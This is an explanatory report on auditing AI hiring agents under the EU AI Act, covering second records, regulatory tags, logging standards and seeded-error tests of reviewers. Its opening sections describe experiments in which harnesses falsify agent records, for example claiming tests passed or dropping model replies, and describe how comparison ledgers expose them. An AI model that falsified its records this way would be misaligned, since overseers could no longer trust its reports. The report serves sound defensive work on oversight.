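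In the simplest test, the researchers made one harness, aider, falsify its record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a false claim that all tests had passed. A hash chain over aider's record verified in all 28 runs and exposed none of the falsehoods, because a hash chain protects false entries too. Comparing the record with the ledger exposed all 28, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers knew in advance what was false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites these figures from an earlier version of the study, and the current version confirms them.

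In a harder and more informative test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before the runs and then checked each record by itself, as an auditor would. Across 84 runs of three harnesses, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. They later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, which brought the total to 116 of 122 alterations (95%), with no false alarms in 140 unaltered records.

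In an earlier test, before the comparison reached zero false alarms, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the log of model messages does not contain it. After the researchers exempted such cases, one false alarm remained. The first comparison of an unfamiliar hiring tool would probably also find many harmless differences.

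The ledger also revealed a fault in an unmodified harness, SWE-agent, which accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained a setting it did not accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%), yet each record looked complete. Inspectors are probably more likely to encounter this kind of accidental gap than a forgery, and an honest employer would not know it was there.

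An independent record has to draw on more than what the harness reports. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness report a failed test as passed, both in its own record and to the model. Comparing the harness's record with the ledger's copy of the messages revealed nothing, because both contained the false result. The ledger also kept a separate record of how each program had ended, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

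The same could happen with an approval. If the applicant-tracking system wrongly returns "approved", both the harness log and a ledger of the model's messages will record "approved". The second record has to come from the place where the recruiter logs in and decides. *Hearsay* did not test this, because the researchers answered all confirmation prompts in advance. The study is good evidence that an independent record exposes gaps in the log of an agent's actions, but it contains no evidence about the people overseeing the agent.

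### A gateway that the agent cannot avoid

A second record can show whether a log is complete only if every relevant action has to pass through the checkpoint where that record is made. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) compared the records of such checkpoints with the operating system's records, and they stress that a checkpoint can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. If the hiring agent can also reject people through a job portal's messaging service, the mail server's 300 deliveries may not include every rejection.

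The inspector therefore needs evidence about the network as well as the logs. Dai and colleagues gave each of their 84 runs a closed network whose only exit was the logging program, and no connection by any other route succeeded. A provider could document a similar restriction for its hiring tool, and an inspector could test it by trying to send a letter without going through the logging program.

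A system can also make the action depend on the record. The normal version of Shaw's system stores each decision before it answers, and does not answer if storage fails. Shaw ran 70 tests with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, frozen programs and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every answer had its record. A mail gateway could hold back unapproved rejection letters in the same way, without a blockchain.

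This guarantee does not mean that every recorded decision was carried out. In Shaw's tests, the software recorded 287 decisions that never reached the program that had asked for them, and another 4,548 that arrived after that program's two-second deadline. An inspector should therefore count letters from the mail server's log and approvals from the approval log. Shaw also assumes that the operator is honest and that every action passes through the software.

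### Matching the two records

To compare two logs, the inspector must be able to tell which entries describe the same event. A shared identifier, such as the application number, makes this easy. Without one, the inspector has to match entries by their content, which is hard when, for example, 300 similar rejection letters were sent on the same afternoon.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much this matters in a more difficult situation, in which every available record is incomplete. The study uses capture-recapture, a method known from counting wild animals. Suppose the agent's log lists 240 letters, the applicant database shows 200 at the end of the day, and 160 appear in both. The database therefore shows two thirds of the letters in the log. If it also shows two thirds of the letters that the log missed, the 40 that appear only in the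 database are two thirds of 60. That leaves 20 letters in neither record, for a total of 300. In general:

missing from both = (only in the first × only in the second) ÷ in both = (80 × 40) ÷ 160 = 20

Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that collected the logs. The 95% interval for the estimated number of actions contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Technical problems, mostly with timing, invalidated another 23 runs. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90% target.

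The method needed records of different kinds. It worked well with two activity logs and a record of the final state of the data. When it used only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had hit both logs. An employer therefore gains very little from keeping a second log on the same server.

Bad matching caused errors that were not visible in the output. Matching actions by their content lowered the share of correct intervals from 94.8% to 89.3% in simulations of an office task, and from 94.6% to 40.1% in simulations of managing computer infrastructure. The estimate also failed, again with no sign in the output, when the logs were more likely to lose the actions that the final state could not show. An excess loss of one fifth on those actions reduced the share of correct intervals to 18.7%.

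Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing events. An inspector might learn from it that about 20 rejections left no record, which would justify a closer look, but not which applicants received them or whether anyone had reviewed their applications.

### When one firm keeps both records

All three logs in the email case belong to the same firm. The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, while the identity team exports the log of grants and the IT department exports the delivery log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that the other two teams record events accurately and that the audited party cannot alter their logs. This is plausible if the concern is a software fault or a careless user, but less so if it is a director who can give orders to all three teams.

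A record is therefore independent of particular people, and an inspector should ask which ones. For the hiring tool, the options look roughly like this:

| Who keeps the second record | What it can expose | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another program with the same administrator | Gaps in the harness's log and false statements by the agent | An administrator who edits both records |
| Another department with its own passwords | Changes made by the recruitment team | An order from senior management |
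| Another company, such as an email provider | Changes made by the employer | Anything that never reached that company |
| The applicant | A letter that the employer's records omit or misdate | Whether anyone approved the letter |

An ordinary employer could manage the second arrangement fairly easily, and it would probably catch most accidental gaps, but it does not protect against a dishonest employer. Dai and colleagues accept the same limit for their ledger, which proves nothing if its operator can rewrite it.

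Their remedy was a copy held by someone other than the operator. OpenAI had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and each one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so an employer cannot rely on finding a complete set. These copies also show only what the model received and wrote. If the recruiter makes decisions in the hiring tool, the company that provides the tool is the natural choice to keep an outside record of approvals. That company has a commercial interest in making its customers look compliant, but falsifying records for one of them would be a considerable risk.

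The AI Act's logging provisions do not require a second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that official guidance call for every deployment to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. In hiring, this would be a modest demand because mail servers already log deliveries. The new work would be adding the application number to each log and investigating any differences.

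Until then, an inspector can use existing records. Rejected applicants have their letters, with the time of arrival, and the inspector can look for each letter in the employer's log. But sampling is a poor way to find a small gap. If the log omits 3 of 300 letters, a random sample of 30 applicants has only a 27% chance of including any of the three. If a job board forwarded all the applications, its list of applicants would be more useful, because the inspector could check every name.

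## Tagging logged events with the legal duties they bear on

An inspector may not be able to answer legal questions from even a complete, unaltered log, because software and law use different categories. The hiring tool's log might contain the line "14:06:40, user R-17, case 212, status 3 to 4", where the tool's programmers know that status 4 means "rejection confirmed". The inspector wants to know whether someone with the authority to reverse the rejection looked at it in time, but nothing in the line links it to that question.

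A regulatory tag is a machine-readable label that ties a logged event to a legal category or duty. The AI Act does not use the term. A tag might read "human decision on an employment recommendation; bears on Article 14(4)(d)", the provision on disregarding or reversing an output. If forty employers used the same tags, an inspector could find every such decision without learning each employer's status codes.

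### What a record needs to answer a legal question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a July 2026 report by Jeroen Janssen, proposes a criterion for whether a record can settle a question of fact. The criterion applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events. It does not cover fairness and non-discrimination, which are properties of many decisions together, so a tag on one rejection cannot show whether the tool discriminates.

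Under this criterion, a record can answer a legal question only if it contains two things:

- **Typing**, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category in question.
- **The relation** on which the answer depends, such as where information came from, or whether a permission was in force when someone used it.

Janssen illustrates this with a firm that uses two AI agents. One may read confidential documents about a deal, and the other may send messages to a trading desk. The log shows a permitted read followed by a permitted message. To find out whether confidential information reached the traders, an investigator needs tags that mark the documents as confidential and the desk as barred from seeing them, and a record of whether the message drew on the documents.

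### "Was a human able to intervene?"

One of Janssen's examples is the central question of Article 14. The answer depends on whether a person had the authority to intervene, and a usable period in which to do it, when the decision was made. Suppose the hiring tool's log contains three entries:

- 14:02:10: tool proposes rejecting applicant 212
- 14:06:40: account R-17 confirms
- 14:45:00: rejection letter sent

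The three entries cannot show whether the recruiter really had almost 43 minutes to stop the letter. The recruiter may have been able to reverse the rejection at any time before 14:45. But the entries would be the same if a manager had withdrawn the recruiter's right to reverse rejections that morning and, at 14:03, the tool had put the letter in a mail queue from which nobody could recall it.

Two more fields in the log would show whether the recruiter could have stopped the letter. The **authority state** records what the recruiter was allowed to do at that moment, and the **intervention window** records when a reversal would still have stopped the letter. The recruiter could have stopped it if the fields read "may reverse, permission in force at 14:06:40" and "open from 14:02:10 to 14:45:00", but not if they read "may not reverse" and "closed at 14:03:00".

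Both fields supply relations. The record also needs type labels that the example leaves implicit, such as one showing that R-17 is a person's account and not a program's. The criterion does not specify how many minutes count as usable, so the inspector still has to judge that.

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can meet it and still be incomplete, wrongly typed or written in bad faith. The claim of necessity is also more modest than it sounds, because Janssen defines a bare log as one without information about authority. It follows almost immediately that such a log cannot be used to answer a question about authority. The report acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if records in use already contained typing and relations.

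Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether the criterion matters in practice. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and auditing would examine the same cases, drawn from EU enforcement over automated decisions. The first panel would get only a log of actions, the second would also get the relations between events, and the third would get the log, the relations and the legal types. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. Janssen had not yet recruited the panels when the report came out.

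The criterion does not require a tag in every log entry, because Janssen accepts any "functionally equivalent form". An employer with a dated list of permissions and a reliable record of its mail queue could answer the question about applicant 212 by combining the two. Tags would save the inspector that work and make it harder for the employer to choose a permission after the fact to justify what it did.

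### A tagged record for applicant 212

A record of one rejection could look like this. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Provision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Selection of job applicants | Annex III, point 4, which lists employment uses as high-risk |
| System's recommendation | Reject; score 41 out of 100; warning "degree certificate missing"; tool version 3.2 | Article 12(2), monitoring the system's operation |
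| What the reviewer saw | Score, warning and page 1 of the application, from 14:02:10 to 14:06:40; hash of the displayed content | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), understanding the system and interpreting its output |
| Authority held | R-17 may reverse any rejection for this vacancy; permission in force at 14:06:40 | Article 26(2), assigning people with the necessary authority |
| Time available | Reversal possible from 14:02:10 to 14:45:00; 24 other cases waiting | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), overriding and interrupting |
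| Decision | Rejection confirmed at 14:06:40 | Article 14(4)(d) |
| Reason | "No degree certificate, which this vacancy requires" | Article 26(1), if the provider's instructions require a reason |

The tags deliberately mark events as relevant to a duty, not as proof that it was met or breached. Suppose the certificate was on page 4 of the application and the tool had failed to read it. An inspector could work out from this record that the recruiter had the authority and the time to check, saw a warning about the certificate, and never opened page 4. No field labels this a violation, but the inspector would know what to ask the recruiter. Deciding whether the recruiter generally catches such mistakes requires a test on many cases.

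The record has no field for Article 14(4)(b), on awareness of automation bias. A provider could log that the tool displayed a warning about the bias and tag that event with the provision, but the tag would suggest that the overseer was aware of the bias, when the event shows only that the warning was displayed. It is better to leave the provision untagged so that the gap in the evidence is visible.

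The reliability of each field depends on which component fills it in. The authority entry should come from the system that manages permissions, the window from the mail server that can hold or release the letter, and the displayed content from the recruiter's screen software. If the hiring agent filled in all seven fields, the record would be no more reliable than the agent's own report.

### Comparison with two published schemes

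*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a minimum logging schema for work that people and AI do together. It covers six things:

- authority transitions, where control passes between person and system;
- the system's declared role compared with its observed role;
- oversight checkpoints;
- repair episodes, where someone notices a misunderstanding and corrects it;
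- grounding signals, which in research on conversation are signs that both sides understand the same thing;
- who owns the final decision.

The paper applies the schema to an invented hiring workflow and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares.

Authority, checkpoints and ownership of the decision roughly match fields in the record for applicant 212. Comparing declared and observed roles adds something that no single record can contain. An employer may describe its tool as an adviser, but if recruiters confirm all 4,000 of its recommendations in a year, the tool's observed role is closer to decision-maker. Repair episodes would also be worth adding. If the recruiter had found the certificate and told the tool to score the application again, an entry recording this would be good evidence of active oversight.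 However, the six headings do not explicitly include the time available or the contents of the screen, although either could fit under "oversight checkpoints". Without the time available, the record would not be enough to answer Janssen's question.

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) start with the Act's demands on high-risk systems, divide them into eleven requirements, and assign checks to each. A check is either a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

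They list seven checks for human oversight. These include confirming that an operator can take control at any time, that operators can supervise the system, and that tamper-evident logs record its actions. The fields on authority and time would give an assessor something concrete to examine for the first check.

All seven oversight checks are controls, whereas the list for technical robustness includes stress tests and simulated attacks. An employer could therefore pass every oversight check without anyone measuring what its recruiters notice. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive, and adding a test for oversight seems sensible.

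### What the draft logging standards cover

Tags are useful across companies only if everyone uses the same ones, which standards normally define. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two forthcoming standards fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, supplies the technical foundation for AI logging. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, connects that foundation to the AI Act and is meant to give providers who follow it a presumption of conformity.

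Neither standard was final in June 2026. Smith reported that month that the international text had reached the final-draft stage and that the European one had gone out for enquiry, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The European Parliament's research service found that by 21 October 2026 the standards organisations had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. They had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A catalogue entry lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1.

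The version of the international draft that went to a vote in November 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes the oversight triggers as interventions by users or operators. On that description, a recruiter who overrides the tool triggers an entry, but one who confirms 300 rejections may not, because confirming a recommendation is arguably not an intervention. The log could therefore omit the confirmations, which an inspector most needs to see.

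The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft comes close to recommending tags. It states that logs can contribute to compliance if they are "reliably mapped to relevant regulatory or organizational requirements". But the data structure in the draft's annex is only an example, and VDE notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema. So two providers could follow the standard and still produce records that an inspector cannot easily compare.

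The European draft, prEN 18229-1, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without containing anything about the recruiter. The draft's table of contents lists "natural persons involved in review" only under remote biometric identification, which fits the narrower reading of Article 12.

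The draft's definition of "event" could help, though, because it includes an expected change that does not occur. If the employer's procedure calls for a review before each letter is sent, the software can therefore log and tag "no review before sending" as an event. Inspectors would find that entry much easier to use than the absence of an entry.

Fuller coverage of reviewers may have to wait for the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standardisation organisations, decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, in which case comments from the enquiry go into the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, a request for reviewer fields in hiring systems would not affect the first edition.

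### A draft protocol that sorts decisions by human involvement

Some companies have proposed their own tags. *Operating Model Protocol (OMP) Core*, by Adebayo and Apalowo (2026), who both work for the company Veridom, describes a protocol that assigns every AI decision to one of three routes. They published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and this one is due to expire on 14 November 2026.

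- **Autonomous**: the system acts without human review.
- **Assisted**: a named person reviews the recommendation before the final action.
- **Escalated**: a rule has blocked the decision or the system's confidence is too low, so a person must intervene before it can proceed.

The firm's configuration, not the model, determines the route. *OMP Domain Profile* (Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola, 2026), a companion draft on the AI Act, defines "assisted" and "escalated".

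The core draft's main addition is a check that the person named in a tamper-evident record was entitled to decide, which the record alone does not prove. For assisted and escalated decisions, it requires the software to link the person to a document that grants the authority, and to check the document's scope, dates and revocation status at the time of the decision. If a check fails, the software blocks the action and records "authority unbound" with the reason. If the recruiter's permission had expired the day before, applicant 212's letter would not go out, and the log would record the expiry.

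The record must also include how the software found the document. If someone attached the document after the decision, the software must flag the record for review. This is a good defence against an employer that finds the right paperwork only after a complaint.

The authority record has no field for the intervention window, so it supplies only half of the information needed to answer Janssen's question. Adebayo and Apalowo also exempt autonomous decisions from the authority check, so an employer that sent its rejections down the autonomous route would need no authorised reviewer, and its records would be complete and show that none was required.

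The companion draft is meant to prevent this, and it contains real regulatory tags. One field holds the Annex III category, for example "4-employment". Another records, as true or false, whether the Article 14 oversight requirement applies to the decision. If it applies, the software must send the case to a person. Because the tag affects this routing as well as informing inspectors, a wrong "false" could let a rejection go out without review unless another of the draft's rules caught it.

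### A precedent in financial markets

EU law already requires investment firms to record whether a person or an algorithm made a decision. Under Article 26 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014 (MiFIR), they must report their transactions to the financial authority by the end of the next working day. Each report must identify the persons and computer algorithms within the firm responsible for the investment decision and for executing the transaction. Firms have had to do this since January 2018, so standardised tags about decision-makers are feasible on a large scale.

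Article 8 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 covers investment decisions that a firm makes for itself or under a client's mandate to invest at the firm's discretion. If several people in the firm took the decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. The firm must give each algorithm a designation unique to its code or trading strategy, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm.

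Three features would suit hiring well. The fields record facts about who decided, not a statement that the firm complied with the law. The criteria are set before the decision, so the firm cannot choose whom to hold responsible after something goes wrong. The report reaches the authority within a day or so, and the firm cannot quietly change the authority's copy.

The rule on mixed decisions would suit hiring less well. Article 9 of the delegated regulation requires a firm to determine whether a person or an algorithm is primarily responsible when both take part in executing a transaction. An employer given the same choice would probably name the recruiter every time. A hiring record should therefore have separate fields for what the tool recommended and what the person decided, as the one for applicant 212 does. Even in finance, the report shows only whom the firm holds responsible, so it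 doesn't distinguish a trader who follows a model's suggestion without thinking from one who studies it carefully.

### Who assigns the tag

The provider knows what each event in its software means but may not know how a particular employer uses the tool. The employer knows this but has an interest in favourable tags. A language model could assign the tags, but then the evidence would include another AI system's judgement.

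Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, tested automatic labelling on answers to compliance questionnaires. Their system uses fixed rules and a language model to identify gaps under the AI Act, including gaps in logging and oversight. On 41 answers about nine AI systems, it scored 0.831 on a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed gaps, where 1 is perfect. The best competing method scored 0.533. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.831 would mean that about one label in six was wrong and one gap in six was missed. That is useful for drafting a to-do list but too unreliable for evidence that nobody checks. Log events may be harder or easier to label than questionnaire answers.

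The system identified every gap in log retention correctly, but only under a simplified version of the law. It used a fixed rule that compared the stated retention period with six months, which is the legal minimum. A firm that needed to keep its logs for two years could pass this rule with a stated period of seven months.

It would be sensible for the provider to assign factual types when it designs the software, and for a standard or an authority to publish the table that links those types to legal provisions. The employer would then have little to tag, and an inspector could check the table once instead of every record.

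### Tags that assert a conclusion

The worst tag would be "Article 14 satisfied". Article 14 is mainly a requirement on how the provider designs the system, so a single rejection cannot satisfy it. Whether oversight is effective also depends on training, workload and results, which a single event does not record. Software can easily count such tags, and a manager might then present "300 of 300 decisions compliant" to an inspector. If the log is tamper-evident, this unsupported conclusion would come with a valid cryptographic proof, although the proof would only show that the tags had not been altered.

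Facts and conclusions are not always easy to separate. "Authority valid" in the Veridom protocol is the result of a check, and "Article 14 applies" is a legal judgement, though usually an easy one. Such tags are acceptable if the record also contains what an inspector needs to repeat the check or judgement. Adebayo and Apalowo keep the document's scope, dates and hash for this purpose, and they leave final decisions about legal authority to courts and regulators.

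### Wrong tags and changing rules

Tags can be wrong because someone misread the law. For example, the companion draft by Adebayo and colleagues cites Article 12(2) for the claim that logs for all high-risk systems must include at least the period of use, the reference database and the input data. That list is in Article 12(3) and applies only to remote biometric identification, as VDE states. A hiring tool built on the draft would tag database checks with Article 12(2)(b), which concerns post-market monitoring. The employer would collect more data than the Act requires and point inspectors to the wrong provision.

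The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues could cause a similar problem if a software company turned it directly into tags. Three of its seven checks for human oversight concern informed consent, user preferences and opting out, none of which Article 14 mentions, so an applicant's click on "I agree" would be tagged as evidence of human oversight.

A correct tag can also become wrong when the law changes. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the Article 12 duties would take full effect on 2 August 2026. That was right at the time, but before that date the EU postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. Software configured in April might have tagged a rejection on 3 August with a duty that did not yet apply, even though it would still be true that R-17 confirmed the rejection at 14:06:40.

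For this reason, it is better to keep the facts in the tamper-evident log and the links to legal duties in a separate table with a version number and date. When the law changes, or a court interprets "effectively" in a new way, someone can publish a new table without changing the log. Regulators still need access to the old tables, because an inspector in 2030 who examines a rejection from 2028 has to apply the rules that were in force in 2028.

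## Testing whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

A complete, well-tagged log can show that recruiter R-17 opened an application, had the authority to reverse the rejection, and confirmed it, but not whether R-17 would have noticed a mistake. An employer asked about this will probably offer the approvals, review times and override rate (the share of recommendations the reviewer reverses) that its software already records.

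### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the hiring tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A reads the applications and overrides 40 recommendations, 35 of which were wrong. Reviewer B wants to look diligent and overrides 40 at random. Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, about 2 of the 40 that B overrides will be wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
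|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |
| Errors remaining after review | 20 | 86 |

A and B have the same override rate and the same number of approvals, but A reduces the number of errors from 50 to 20, while B increases it to 86.

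An override rate can still set an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a separate check finds that 5% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, and a recruiter overrides only 0.1% of all recommendations, that recruiter is catching at most one error in 50. Without an estimate of the tool's error rate, a low override rate could mean either that the recruiter is careless or that the tool is very good.

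Review times can similarly show that reviewers could not have checked every case carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases. Someone who skims all 82 answers and someone who studies the 20 hardest have the same average time but may catch very different numbers of errors.

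### Signal detection: sensitivity and response bias

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI system, so overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and overriding a sound recommendation is a false alarm.

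The theory separates two things that an override rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same impression of the evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the two reviewers:

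- Reviewer A: z(0.70) − z(0.0053) = 0.52 − (−2.56) = 3.08
- Reviewer B: z(0.04) − z(0.04) = 0

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from sound ones at all. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard model, in which d′ is the distance between two bell curves, one for the evidence from wrong cases and one for the evidence from sound ones. Reviewer A's curves are about three standard deviations apart, so they hardly overlap.

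Reviewer A could still do better by overriding more readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no separate value, it reduces to:

best threshold = (sound cases ÷ wrong cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The result is a likelihood ratio. The reviewer should override a recommendation only when the evidence is at least that many times more likely if the recommendation is wrong than if it is sound. If a wrongful rejection is ten times as bad as a needless interview, the best threshold is (950 ÷ 50) × (1 ÷ 10) = 1.9, but A's results imply a threshold of about 23. With the same d′ and a threshold of 1.9, A would catch about 45 of the 50 errors and reverse about 38 sound recommendations. The total harm, measured in needless interviews, would fall from 155 to about 88.

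Reviewers with low sensitivity need training, more information or more time. If their threshold is too high, they need different instructions or incentives, such as the removal of a rule that requires written justification only for overrides. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI miss such shifts in threshold.

### How to run a seeded-error test

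In practice the employer does not know which 50 recommendations are wrong. A seeded-error test gets around this by placing known mistakes among real cases. For the hiring tool, it could work as follows:

1. Collect realistic errors. Good sources are mistakes that applicants have complained about and limitations that the provider has disclosed, such as unread certificates or misjudged career breaks. Two or three experienced recruiters judge each case separately, without seeing the tool's score, and the tester drops any case on which they disagree. The set should include hard errors as well as obvious ones.
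2. Build complete test applications around these errors, and an equal number in which the tool's recommendation is sound. The sound cases are needed to measure false alarms. They also stop reviewers from treating every artificial-looking application as an error.
3. Hide the test cases in the normal queue, in random positions and on unannounced days. Recruiters may know that the employer runs tests, but not which cases are tests.
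4. Protect real applicants. The tester should never change a recommendation about a live application. Test cases should use invented people, and the mail gateway should block their letters. The log should mark them in a field that reviewers cannot see, so that nobody later counts them as real decisions. The employer should also reduce the normal caseload by the number of test cases, or real applicants will get less attention.
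5. Score hits and false alarms together, and record the workload and the time of day.
6. Repeat the test after a change in the tool, the staff or the caseload. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners monitored AI agents more or less closely depending on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue, so a result from a quiet morning may not hold at the end of a busy week.

Small tests often produce perfect scores, for which d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to the number of hits and one to the total number of errors in the test. A recruiter who catches 30 out of 30 errors then gets a hit rate of 30.5 ÷ 31, or 98.4%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

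Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a recruiter catches 27 of 30 seeded errors, the hit rate is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 74% to 97%. An employer could not use this result to show that the recruiter catches at least 80% of such errors. With 270 of 300, the interval narrows to about 86% to 93%. If a recruiter handles 300 rejections a day and 3% of them are seeded errors, the recruiter would see 30 seeded errors in just over three days but would need almost seven working weeks to see 300. Pooling the results of ten recruiters is faster but gives little information about any one of them.

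### What airports have learned from fictional threats

Airports have long used a similar test. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a security screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether it had inserted a threat. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image, so the test does not replace the real check. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, which sets a precedent for regulating human reviewers by their measured performance.

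In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 such tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Fictional threats appeared in about 2.9% of bags.

They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests. Thirty seeded errors are therefore probably too few to rank recruiters, although recruiters may differ from one another more or less than screeners do.

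The test became less informative as scores rose. In the last six months, it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, probably because so many screeners were close to the maximum score. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. An employer whose recruiters catch 98% of seeded errors should suspect that the errors are too easy.

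The researchers also tested whether the scores predict the detection of real objects. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those with better scores on fictional threats also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of success rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score. But detection rates were higher for fictional threats than for real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener finds 90% of real weapons.

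One reason could be that some fictional threats look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images and found that 34% showed a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2025) estimated that badly aligned threats inflated the scores only slightly. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

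The airport data cannot be used to calculate false-alarm rates, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those did break a rule. Buser and colleagues describe a variant that shows complete prepared bags, including harmless ones, so it can measure false alarms. A hiring test would use complete applications anyway, so it could measure them from the start.

Screeners also work under conditions few recruiters have. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits continuous screening to 20 minutes, although little is known about how performance changes over time. The airport results show that people can find rare problems when they have training, feedback and short shifts, but not that a recruiter with 300 files and no feedback can do the same.

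### Experiments on people who work with AI

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concluded that most research found people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. It also argued that policies that assume otherwise create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable. The research it reviewed predates today's generative AI.

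In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and is based almost entirely on newer studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples.

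A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be useful if they prevent the few most harmful errors, and most of the studies measured overall performance on a task. Still, these averages give an employer with a very accurate tool reason to worry that its recruiters, like reviewer B, add more errors than they remove. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this analysis was exploratory. A recruiter might therefore contribute more by phoning applicants about missing certificates than by rescoring every application.

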